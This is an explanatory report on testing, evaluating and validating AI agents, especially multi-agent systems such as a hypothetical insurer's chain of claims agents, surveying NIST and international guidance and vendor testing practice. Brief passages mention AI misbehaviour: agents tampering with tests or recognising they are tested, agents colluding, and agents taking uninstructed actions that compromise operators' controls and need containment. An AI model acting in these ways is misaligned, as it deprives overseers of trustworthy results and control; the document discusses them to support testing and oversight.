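# Testing AI agents before deployment, and whether the results hold for multi-agent systems

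## What TEVV means and how a multi-agent system differs from one agent

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is how an organisation gathers evidence that an AI system works and is fit for its use. Manufacturing, medical care and nuclear energy have long had their own versions of it. Companies now apply it to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as looking up a record or sending a payment, as well as by writing text. A company that sells an agent has usually tested it on its own set of tasks, and a company that buys one often runs a trial before relying on it.

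Most of these tests put one agent or product through one task at a time, but some deployments now use several agents together. Suppose an insurer buys a system of four agents to handle household claims. The intake agent turns the customer's form and documents into a claim record. The coverage agent checks that record against the policy, the fraud agent looks for signs that the claim is false, and the payment agent calculates the amount owed and pays it. The vendor has tested each agent separately on an internal benchmark, which is a private set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and each scored 95%. Can the insurer infer from those scores how well the four agents will work together?

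The example is invented, but insurers do run similar systems. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, live in Australia since July 2025, in which seven agents handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. A planner agent starts the work and another agent watches over data security. Others check the customer's cover, look up the weather, screen for fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then writes a summary for a human employee, who decides whether to pay. Claims reach that final review in less than five minutes, and Allianz credits the system with an 80% cut in processing and settlement time. Allianz is also developing agents with the AI company Anthropic to handle motor and health insurance claims, from intake documents to claims processing. The article gives no figure for how often Nemo's seven agents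 reach a wrong recommendation, which is what matters here. At the invented insurer, unlike in Nemo, nobody approves the individual payments, so the result depends on the agents alone.

### Four words that people use interchangeably

The four terms in TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) do not yet have settled definitions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requested public comment on how to define them when it released its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The definitions below follow an earlier NIST outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), which is the most careful attempt so far to separate the terms.

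Evaluation, the broadest term, covers any documented way of determining whether, or how far, a system meets a set of criteria, including qualitative methods such as interviewing claims staff about an agent's work. Testing is a method of evaluation in which the evaluator measures a defined characteristic using a procedure that someone else could repeat. Examples include scoring an agent on a fixed dataset and sending it many queries at once to see how it handles the load. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and either may use tests. Verification checks whether a system meets the specification its builders worked to, while validation checks whether it serves its intended use in its real setting.

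A system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the specification requires the coverage agent to reject any claim for spoiled food that comes without a receipt. The vendor runs a thousand sample claims, and the agent rejects every claim that lacks a receipt and none that has one, so it passes verification. Then a storm cuts the power to a suburb, where hardly anyone has kept receipts for the food in their freezer. The agent turns down hundreds of customers whose policies cover the loss, exactly as its specification requires. It has failed validation, and further testing against the specification could not have exposed the problem, because the specification itself is wrong.

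An agent can also fail a test yet serve its user well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service, in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The agent failed the test as written, though Anthropic judged that it had found the user a better solution. An airline might disagree, since the loophole was in its own policy. Whether an agent is "fit for its intended use" therefore depends on whose use is meant, because a customer and a company can want different things from it.

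This is one reason it matters who does the testing. Standards bodies distinguish three parties, which NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* describes as the supplier, the purchaser or user, and an independent body with no interest in the deal between them. Governments have a separate role where regulation applies. For AI agents, the three parties are the vendor, the buyer and the outside evaluator. They differ in knowledge as well as interests. NIST points out that a model's developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the requirements and the context but lacks technical insight. So a vendor is well placed to verify an agent but badly placed to validate it. In the example, the vendor has given the insurer its scores but has probably never seen the insurer's claims.

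### What a benchmark score belongs to

Those scores apply to a specific agent, not to its model alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a language model together with software that lets it work in a loop, planning a step, acting through the available tools and observing the result before planning the next. The loop distinguishes an agent from a fixed workflow, in which a model fills in one stage and a script does the rest. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the additional software that supplies tools and memory. Anthropic uses the two words interchangeably. The difference matters little to a tester, so "scaffold" here covers both.

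Testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold around it together, as Anthropic points out. If the vendor moves the fraud agent to a newer model, or gives it access to another database, the old 95% result was measured on a different system from the one now in use.

The loop also has a simple mathematical form, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write out. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ, which starts with the task instructions. A decision function π, which in practice is the language model, picks the next action from that history:

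αₜ = π(*h*ₜ)

The environment returns an observation *o*ₜ, the scaffold appends the pair (αₜ, *o*ₜ) to the history, and the agent chooses again. When the history grows too long for the model to read, the scaffold shortens it. Everything the agent does next depends on what is in *h*ₜ. In a test, the tester controls what goes into the history, but in a working multi-agent system other agents add to it too.

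A trace is the full record of a run, including the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results. It is different from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The payment agent could likewise close a claim as paid when no money has moved. A system with several agents has a trace for each agent, plus the messages between them, and an investigator may need all of it to find where a claim went wrong.

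An internal benchmark is a set of tasks, each with defined inputs and a criterion for success. Because a language model's output varies from one run to the next, testers give the agent several attempts, or trials, at each task. Each trial is scored by a grader, which may be a person, code that checks a database, or a model judge (another language model instructed to mark the work). Vendors seldom publish the tasks. The insurer therefore sees "95%" but not which claims were in the test, how many trials the vendor ran, or what counted as a pass, and each of those choices can change the score.

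### What makes a system multi-agent

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of multi-agent security, defines a multi-agent system as one with at least two separate participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared data, joint decisions or delegated actions. The number of models doesn't matter. Four agents that all run on the same model are a multi-agent system if they meet that condition. A single agent that consults three models internally, one to plan, one to criticise and one to check, is not a multi-agent system if all the steps stay within one participant. A program that sends one model the same question ten times and takes the most common answer is not one either.

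Reid and colleagues count indirect links between agents, such as a shared file, as well as direct messages. Two office assistants that edit the same calendar therefore form a multi-agent system, even if nobody planned one. Based on conversations with companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues report that deliberate coordination between agents is still rare in business, with coding tools the main exception, and that agents more often interact by accident through shared documents. Project Nemo suggests that deliberate coordination may be somewhat more advanced in insurance. The researchers also warn that a system can grow without its owner noticing. If a customer files a claim through an AI browser, the browser joins the insurer's four agents as a fifth that the insurer does not govern.

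Kim and colleagues describe a system of agents as *S* = (*A*, *E*, *C*, Ω). *A* is the set of agents. *E* is the environment they share, which for the insurer is the claim files, the policy database and the payment system. *C* is the communication pattern, a list of which agents can send information to which. Ω is the orchestration rule, which determines how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether an orchestrator (an agent or program that assigns work to the others and collects their results) may overrule them, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the work stops.

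Four common arrangements differ in *C* and Ω. In the table, *n* is the number of worker agents and *k* is the number of steps each may take.

| Arrangement | Who sends information to whom | How the system reaches a result | Calls to the model, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent to an aggregator, never to each other | The aggregator joins the outputs together | *nk* |
| Centralised | Orchestrator to agents and back | The orchestrator directs and reviews the work over *r* rounds | *rnk* |
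| Decentralised | Every agent to every other | The agents debate for *d* rounds and seek consensus | *dnk* |
| Hybrid | As in centralised, plus some direct exchange between agents | The orchestrator directs, with side discussion | *rnk*, plus the side exchanges |

The independent arrangement barely qualifies as multi-agent under the interaction test, because no worker learns what another has done. Kim and colleagues also barred their aggregator from comparing the answers it received. The arrangement is a useful baseline because it keeps the number of agents the same but removes communication between them, so researchers can separate the effect of having more agents from the effect of communication.

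The insurer's system, as sold, is a chain, one of the patterns that Yang and colleagues list alongside rings, trees and stars. The intake agent passes its record to the coverage agent, which passes the claim to the fraud agent and then on to payment, though an agent that finds something missing can send the claim back. The agents interact at these handoffs, where one passes work, data or authority to another. The vendor could instead have used an orchestrator to send each claim to the coverage and fraud agents at the same time, read both answers and overrule either. Or it could have had all four agents discuss every claim until they agreed. Each design would have different ways of going wrong, but the four agents' benchmark scores would be 95% in all of them.

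### Emergent failure and transfer

Reid and colleagues illustrate one such failure with a hypothetical travel assistant. A contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney next week, with two nights at a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes the request on accurately, in plain text, to a second agent that makes bookings. The message omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Testing each agent separately would have missed the problem, because the chatbot relayed the request faithfully and the booking agent would have booked correctly if a tester had given it complete requests.

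That is an emergent failure, which arises from the interaction of agents and does not appear when each is tested alone. Not all failures in multi-agent systems are emergent. Yang and colleagues devised a classification for security problems that fits ordinary errors just as well. Some failures are inherited. If the coverage agent misreads a clause about flood damage, it will do so with or without other agents, and a good benchmark for that agent should catch the error. Interaction can also amplify an existing fault, as when the intake agent gets a date wrong, three other agents treat it as correct, and the system pays a claim on a lapsed policy. Other failures exist only in the combination: the coverage agent leaves identity checks to the fraud agent, the fraud agent takes an approved claim as a sign that the check has happened, and both have followed their specifications. Finally, some properties,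 most obviously collusion, have no meaning for a single agent.

An evaluator can tell these apart by removing the link between the agents, rerunning the same case and checking whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. This method does not work for collusion, which by definition disappears once the agents cannot interact.

Engineers usually handle complexity by testing the parts of a system, then testing how they fit together. NIST cautions that this is hard to do with many AI systems because their components behave unpredictably and influence one another in several directions at once. It also cautions that a component that works well in one evaluation may not perform similarly where people and organisations interact with it differently. Both cautions concern transfer, the degree to which a result from one test setting predicts behaviour in another. A score might transfer well to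 routine claims but badly to claims made in the week after a storm. Reid and colleagues use the word "validity" for a related idea, how well an evaluation predicts behaviour in deployment, and list what undermines it, such as simplifying assumptions in the test and later changes in the environment.

A 95% benchmark score may not hold for the insurer, because several things change at once. The agents handle claims from the insurer's own customers instead of the vendor's sample claims, which would be a concern even with a single agent. The coverage agent reads records written by the intake agent, including any mistakes, instead of records prepared by a tester. What needs to be measured also changes. The intake agent scored 95% on transcribing documents correctly, and the fraud agent scored 95% on sorting honest claims from false ones. But the insurer needs to know how often a customer with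 a valid claim receives the right amount of money, which none of the four benchmarks measured.

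## What official guidance asks of those who test AI agents

Most official guidance on testing AI agents is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. The vendor of the insurer's four agents could ignore nearly all of it without breaking a rule. The guidance still matters because testers and auditors base their idea of good practice on it, and because a buyer can make it binding on the vendor by writing it into a contract.

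### NIST's framework and its unfinished standard

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI, is the starting point in the United States. It groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Testing belongs mostly to "measure", and NIST says the framework specifically calls for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). An organisation should measure performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, show that the system is valid and reliable, and record how far its results generalise. These are goals, and each organisation has to find its own way to meet them.

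NIST has been working on the method since 2025. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), which supplied the definitions of testing, verification and validation used above, outlines an international standard. NIST plans to write a "zero draft" and give it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States on the joint AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. After that, NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor.

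The standard would be general because NIST thinks the field is moving too fast to fix particular test methods. The outline instead covers the process around a test. The team should first agree its objectives with the people affected, then turn them into measurable criteria. It is easy to choose criteria that don't fully cover the objectives. In NIST's example, an organisation sets out to assess a system's security but examines only the model, and so learns nothing about the infrastructure around it. Organisations should also give their assessors enough resources and independence.

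The outline is most demanding about documentation. A test report should explain what the team could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, why the team made its choices, and how the results might become less relevant over time.

The outline does not mention multi-agent systems. It comes closest in its caution about interacting components, and NIST adds a warning about a "combinatorial explosion" of elements and situations to evaluate. Suppose each of the insurer's four agents can produce a record in five conditions, such as complete, missing a date or self-contradictory. A tester who checks the agents one at a time has 20 cases to cover. Testing all four together involves 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and varying the claims themselves would add more.

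NIST invited comments on the outline until September 2025. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI companies support, objected that NIST had not defined "model" and "system" or explained how testing one differs from testing the other. The Forum pointed out that developers add safeguards to a model before they deploy it, and that some risks show up only in the finished application. By the same reasoning, testing a finished application alone could miss risks that show up only when it works with others, though the Forum did not make this argument. The Forum also wanted separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI. Test requirements are fairly easy to write for a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, because its inputs are narrow and its risks are well understood, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do.

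Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, made a different complaint in *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025). It wanted NIST to use established ideas about measurement, such as test–retest reliability (whether a repeated test gives the same answer), and to deal with test questions that leak into a model's training data. It also wanted organisations to have rules for when and how often to re-evaluate. NIST had already promised to cover validity, reliability and re-evaluation, so much of this is a request for detail, but teams need that detail to decide whether a new model version requires a new test.

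NIST does not appear to have answered the commenters individually. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of 2026 slides, project leader Dunietz reported only that the team was drafting text from the outlines and the feedback. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, NIST reorganised its AI consortium in May 2026 and assigned the TEVV draft to one of the consortium's six task groups. At the end of July, NIST still listed the TEVV document as an outline, while the project's other document, on describing models and datasets to the public, had become a full draft.

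NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework, released in August 2026, is a separate, more practical document. It sets out four stages in which an organisation builds its own assessment from "events" and "tools" that produce data on what it wants to measure. For the insurer, an event might be a simulated week of storm claims, and the thing to measure might be how many customers receive the right amount. NIST says the framework can handle agentic systems as well as other kinds of AI. The comment period closed on 6 October.

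### How to run a benchmark

NIST AI 800-2 is the most detailed American guidance for a team that already has a benchmark to run. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. NIST wrote the draft for technical staff at companies that develop or deploy AI and for outside evaluators. It covers agent systems as well as language models, but only benchmarks that software can run and score automatically. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft's nine practices, which fall into three stages.

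1. **Objectives.** The team decides what it wants to learn, then chooses benchmarks that can tell it. A vendor interested in the coverage agent's typical performance needs a different analysis from one worried about its worst mistake.
2. **Running the test.** The team designs a protocol, writes the code, tracks the results and looks for bugs. The protocol should allow fair comparisons and resemble real use, at a cost the team can bear. The team also chooses how many attempts the agent gets at each task.
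3. **Analysis and reporting.** The team works out how uncertain the score is, shares the details and limits its claims to what the evidence supports.

The draft separates two sources of uncertainty. The agent varies from one attempt to the next, and a different set of claims might have produced a different score. A companion NIST document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as the average, and it lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers liked the structure but wanted reliability to have the same standing as capability.

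None of the nine practices covers interaction between agents, so they give no advice on handoffs. A team could still apply them to an assembled system, since a benchmark of whole claims also needs clear objectives and an accurate margin of error.

AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The international network discussed below was citing the January version in July, and no final text seems to have come out by early December. On 24 November, NIST opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers a different kind of evaluation: studies of how much AI helps a person with a task. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies must now write in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September 2026. The documents cover the same systems as before.

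Ten governments and blocs, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore, run the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, came out in July 2026 and builds on AI 800-2. It is for third-party evaluators, and parts of it are specific enough to follow as written.

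NAAIMES, for example, advises evaluators to split up their test data. Evaluators usually have to adjust their prompts and settings before a model performs as well as it can, and if they do this on the same questions they use for scoring, the score comes out too high. NAAIMES calls reusing questions this way one of the most common and most consequential mistakes. A team with 200 sample claims would experiment freely on about four of them, tune its settings on about 150, and leave the remaining 46 untouched until the final run. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and the network adds that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

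NAAIMES also advises evaluators to:

- compare a model judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample;
- start with small runs, to catch bugs before paying for a full one;
- keep complete logs, along with the model version, the provider and all the settings;
- read transcripts for signs that the model found the answers online, tampered with the test or realised that it was a test.

All of this would help the vendor, but the document leaves out much of what the vendor does. It does not cover building one's own evaluation, such as an internal benchmark, or interpreting the results. It also explicitly excludes agent evaluations, because they raise extra questions about reliability, scaffolds and the isolated environments in which testers run agents. For agent evaluations, NAAIMES refers readers to AI 800-2 and several research papers, while noting that many of the document's practices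 still apply. AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the British member of NAAIMES, reports that members discussed unsolved problems in evaluating agents when they met in Seoul that month.

### International standards, defence and Singapore

ISO and IEC had standards for software testing long before language models. NIST modelled its outline partly on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, which covers the general concepts, and partly on ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. A 2020 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, gives guidelines for testing AI-based systems, and ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, from 2025, applies the 29119 series to AI more fully. These standards are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires them. A buyer should also check which standard a vendor is advertising, because an ISO/IEC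 42001 certificate is evidence that the vendor manages its AI work in an orderly way, but not of how often the coverage agent is right.

The US defence department issues binding rules, but only for itself and, through contracts, its suppliers. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification and validation of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, along with realistic testing. If developers change a weapon after its operational test, they have to test it again. The vendor that moves its fraud agent to a newer model has no such duty. The directive also provides for analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. The department uses this term for what a system does in a complex operating environment, which is broader than failures that arise between agents. In December 2024 the department added a manual, 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous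 systems.

Singapore's voluntary guidance comes closest to addressing the insurer's problem. In January 2026, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which recommends testing agents individually and together because new risks can emerge when they collaborate. The authority also has a *Starter Kit* for testing applications built on language models, which NAAIMES recommends for advice on repeated trials and automated graders.

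### Guidance on several agents

| Document | Status | Who must follow it | What it contains on several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST risk management framework | Published 2023 | Nobody | A mention of interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk |
| NIST TEVV outline | Outline only | Nobody | Nothing by name, though it discusses interacting components |
| NIST AI 800-2 | First public draft | Nobody | Agent systems in scope, no practice on interaction |
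| NAAIMES best practice | Published July 2026 | Nobody | Excludes agent evaluations |
| US defence directive 3000.09 | 2023 version | The defence department | Analysis of emergent behaviour in weapons |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Published January 2026 | Nobody | Recommends testing agents alone and together |

NAAIMES notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to hold up under real conditions. The companies that have signed the code make the underlying models, so it does not bind a vendor that only builds claims agents on top of one.

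NIST has at least begun to ask about groups of agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It defines an agent system broadly enough to include several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them, so the insurer's four agents would count as one system. Three of the questions concern multi-agent use: which threats are unique to it, whether it changes how well security measures work, and how organisations manage the risks when their agents deal with other agents. None of the three is among the nine questions that NIST told respondents to prioritise if they were short of time.

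Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most common request in the filings, made by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was for NIST to add to its existing frameworks rather than create a new one. NIST was already planning additions to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must apply to their information systems. These additions, called "overlays", each adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and another for multi-agent systems.

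Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that NIST expected to publish draft guidance on agents between late summer and early autumn and to finish by 2027. On 20 October, the project's page still described both agent overlays as proposed use cases, and the only draft available there was an annotated outline for predictive AI. A finished overlay could help the insurer stop anyone from tampering with the records that pass between agents, but it wouldn't answer the insurer's question, because a secure payment can still be for the wrong amount.

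Testing can do damage if an agent acts outside the test. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. The three US agencies advise testers to watch for unexpected activity, check that their monitoring works, and strengthen containment before restarting an agent that has misbehaved. They define an incident as significant uninstructed action by "one or more" agents that compromises the operator's controls, so the definition also covers agents acting together.

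NIST is also experimenting with checks that run inside an agent's workflow. *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, a presentation from April 2026, describes tools that use a model judge to compare each cited claim in an AI-written report with its source. One probe looks for changes in certainty, such as "suggests" in the source becoming "proves" in the report. A similar check at a handoff between agents could catch an intake agent that recorded a customer's guess about when the power failed as fact. So far NIST has demonstrated the probes on a research assistant that works from a fixed collection of documents.

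## How vendors test agents before release

Since most of the guidance is voluntary, vendors decide how much to test. Those that test thoroughly tend to follow the same procedure whatever the agent does. They collect tasks, write down what should happen in each, choose a way to score the results and run the full set on every new version. If the score clears a threshold, they release the version and monitor it in real use. Few vendors seem to do all of this.

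### From sample tasks to a release

To build a test set for the coverage agent, the insurer's vendor can use old claims and ask experienced claims handlers to add awkward cases missing from the files, such as a house with two policies. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and found a similar pattern in fields as different as human resources and IT infrastructure. A team starts with a small "golden" set of questions and correct answers, collects what users actually ask, and expands the set as experts review new cases.

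Writing the expected outcomes can be harder than finding the tasks, because people who know a job well leave out what seems obvious to them. For *AlphaEval* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues spent about a month with each of seven companies and built a benchmark of 94 tasks from their work. One company, which handles clinical trial data, first asked for an agent to convert Word documents into JSON, a structured data format. Over several meetings, the researchers learned that the agent would also have to identify the phase of the trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to fields in a form and check the constraints, none of which a test written from the original request would have measured.

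Sometimes the only available answer key is the company's past decisions. For a hiring task, Lu and colleagues gave agents 24 CVs, told them to choose six candidates, and compared their choices with the company's real interview shortlist. This is realistic, but it treats the company's choices as correct. A coverage benchmark built from old claims would have the same weakness. If the insurer's staff had always rejected freezer claims without a receipt, the agent would get full marks for rejecting them too.

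The release threshold depends on how many errors the user can bear. In the hiring task, the pass mark was 0.6 on a measure called F1:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the agent's choices that match the company's, and *R* is the share of the company's choices that the agent found. If the agent and the company each shortlist six people, an agent that matches four of the company's choices scores 0.67 and passes, while one that matches three scores 0.5 and fails. That standard may be good enough for a first sift of applicants whom a person will then interview, but it is far too low for an agent that makes payments. A single score also doesn't distinguish paying a false claim from refusing a valid one, so a careful vendor sets a limit for each. Several of the companies that worked with Lu and colleagues raised their thresholds during the project as agents improved.

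When a new version arrives, the vendor runs the set again and should compare the results claim by claim. On a thousand claims, a version that raises the score from 95% to 96% may have fixed thirty errors and introduced twenty new ones. Pan and colleagues heard from interviewees that a newer model can make an agent worse, because the team has fitted its prompts, software and tests to the old model's behavior. One team had to keep older models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

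After release, the vendor can run an A/B test, giving some customers the new version and others the old one, and compare complaints or corrections. This works best when mistakes show up quickly. One interviewed team, whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, learned of errors only through their consequences, such as financial losses and delayed approvals. The insurer's vendor could also learn of errors late, since a customer who is overpaid may never mention it.

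### Rules, model judges and people

The cheapest scorer is a rule, which is code that checks the result. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect it. In one AlphaEval task, the agent chooses circuit boards from a catalogue of 2,000, and a program checks whether the selection meets the requirements and how its cost compares with the best possible. A rule would suit the payment agent equally well, because the amount owed is a number. But a rule passes only the kinds of solution its author anticipated, which is why the flight-booking test described earlier failed an agent for a solution that Anthropic considered better.

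Rules are also strict about format. Lu and colleagues found agents that produced reasonable analysis in a format the next piece of software couldn't use. A person might overlook the wrong format, but it matters more in a chain of agents, where another program has to process the output.

A model judge can mark work that simple rules can't, such as a letter explaining why an insurer refused a claim. Lu and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, against two human experts on 1,000 scoring decisions. It agreed with the stricter expert 85.0% of the time and with the more lenient one 89.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. But the judge leaned towards leniency. Opus 4.6 was also one of the models being tested, and researchers have found that models tend to favour their own output. A judge built on the same model as the agents may also miss the same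 errors.

Human experts are the best scorers for unfamiliar failures because they can notice a fault that nobody thought to list. But they are slow and expensive, and the two in this study disagreed on about 15% of decisions.

Many teams combine the methods. Every team in Pan and colleagues' interviews that used a model judge also used human reviewers. In two cases, the judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without the random sample, nobody would find the wrong judgments that had high confidence scores.

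### How much testing vendors really do

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed the 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or a pilot. Of the 20 teams, 15 (75%) had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the other five, one wrote its benchmark from scratch with experts, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

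Of the 31 people who answered the survey's question on scoring methods, 74% used human checking, 52% used model judges and 42% used rules. Respondents could choose more than one method. Each person counts for about three percentage points, so the order of the methods is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks and events, and present the results as evidence of how practitioners work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data are also over a year old.

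Lu and colleagues found similar results when they surveyed 27 AI product companies connected with a startup accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and nine relied on inspecting a small set of examples by hand. Only three had a structured test set with automated scoring. At 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task, and 17 companies had low confidence that an update to the model or its instructions improved the product. Most of the companies were young, so established vendors may do better than these figures suggest.

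Vendors have practical reasons for testing so little. Regulated industries have few public datasets, and two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team gives each client different tools, so a test set made for one client doesn't work for another. Coding agents are the exception, because code either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't. The hypothetical vendor in the insurer example has a scored benchmark for each of its four agents, so it is better prepared than most real teams in either study.

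### Limiting the agent instead

Teams that can't show an agent to be reliable often limit what it can do. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of agents took no more than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 gave their agents a largely fixed workflow. One agent that helps clinicians, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

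Other teams let an agent read a live system but not change it, or try its changes in an isolated copy first. Some release it only to their own employees, who can spot mistakes more easily and suffer less from them. If an expert approves every recommendation, as in Allianz's Project Nemo, the vendor needs less proof of accuracy before release and can use the expert's corrections in the next test set.

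These precautions protect much less when agents work in a chain. A limit of ten steps applies to each agent, so the insurer's four agents could take a total of forty steps before anyone looked. No one approves the payments, either. About 92% of the agents in the survey mainly served people, who can notice an odd answer and ask about it, while only 8% served other software. When the intake agent's output goes only to the coverage agent, that informal check is lost, and the vendor has to replace it with testing it may never have needed before.

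### One model in different products

AlphaEval provides the best evidence in these studies against relying on the published scores of the model inside an agent. Lu and colleagues ran the same models inside several commercial products. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 64 out of 100 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, but 53 in OpenAI's Codex. The gap depended heavily on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Opus 4.6 in Codex | Gap |
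|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 36 | 32 | 4 |
| Finance and investment | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| Procurement and operations | 83 | 79 | 4 |
| Software engineering | 71 | 55 | 16 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 50 | 37 | 13 |
| Technology research | 76 | 72 | 4 |
| Average | 64 | 53 | 11 |

The 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers ran the Claude Code version three times, its average had a margin of error of less than two points, though they didn't repeat the Codex runs. A model also doesn't always do best in its maker's product. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 55 in GitHub Copilot, 48 in OpenAI's own Codex and 39 in Claude Code. On one research task, Lu and colleagues traced the difference between Codex and Claude Code to their instructions. Codex's instructions encouraged the model to keep searching, while in Claude Code it gave up.

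Newer models would probably score higher than these. But putting the insurer's coverage agent under an orchestrator, with new instructions and a shared memory, would also change its scaffold, so the vendor would need to test it again.

### What vendors publish

Buyers can see little of this testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. It covered eight kinds of safety information for each agent, such as guardrails, test results and outside testing, and 135 of the 240 fields were empty.

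Only four of the 30 agents had a safety evaluation of the agent itself as well as the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. Nine developers published capability scores, which suggests that some vendors are more willing to publish results that help sell the product.

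A vendor may have run a test even if its field in the index is empty. Staufer and colleagues used public information and gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents built for a single domain, so it wouldn't cover an agent that handles claims.

Vendors disclosed least about the products that companies use to automate their own work, with 66% of the safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Six of the 30 agents support Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different makers exchange messages, and all six are in this group. So the products best equipped to join a multi-agent system are in the group with the least public safety information.

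### Published tests with several agents

AI laboratories disclose more than most vendors, mainly in system cards, which report the tests they ran before releasing a model. These cards rarely include tests of interacting agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* criticises current evaluations for failing to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do, and names Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 as an exception. That card lists multi-agent orchestration among its capability tests.

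The fullest example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. The task was to rebuild a computer program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. Anthropic used 166 such programs and compared three arrangements:

- one agent working alone;
- a team of five equal agents that all saw the full task, sent one another messages and shared code;
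- a lead agent that could create any number of helpers, each of which saw only the lead's instructions.

The five-agent team reached a score of 0.6 in half the time the single agent needed. The lead agent and its helpers had a smaller speedup but finished with the highest score of the three. Both groups used more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than the single agent to reach a given score. Anthropic estimated the times from the amount of text and the time spent on tools, so busy servers don't distort the comparison.

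This is a system-level test because Anthropic scored the finished program rather than each agent's contribution. The result is also encouraging about handoffs, since the group with helpers did better even though the helpers never saw the original task. But the agents could check their work against the original program, and a coverage agent has no similar reference for checking a disputed claim. Anthropic also left out the independent arrangement that Kim and colleagues used as a baseline, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from communication.

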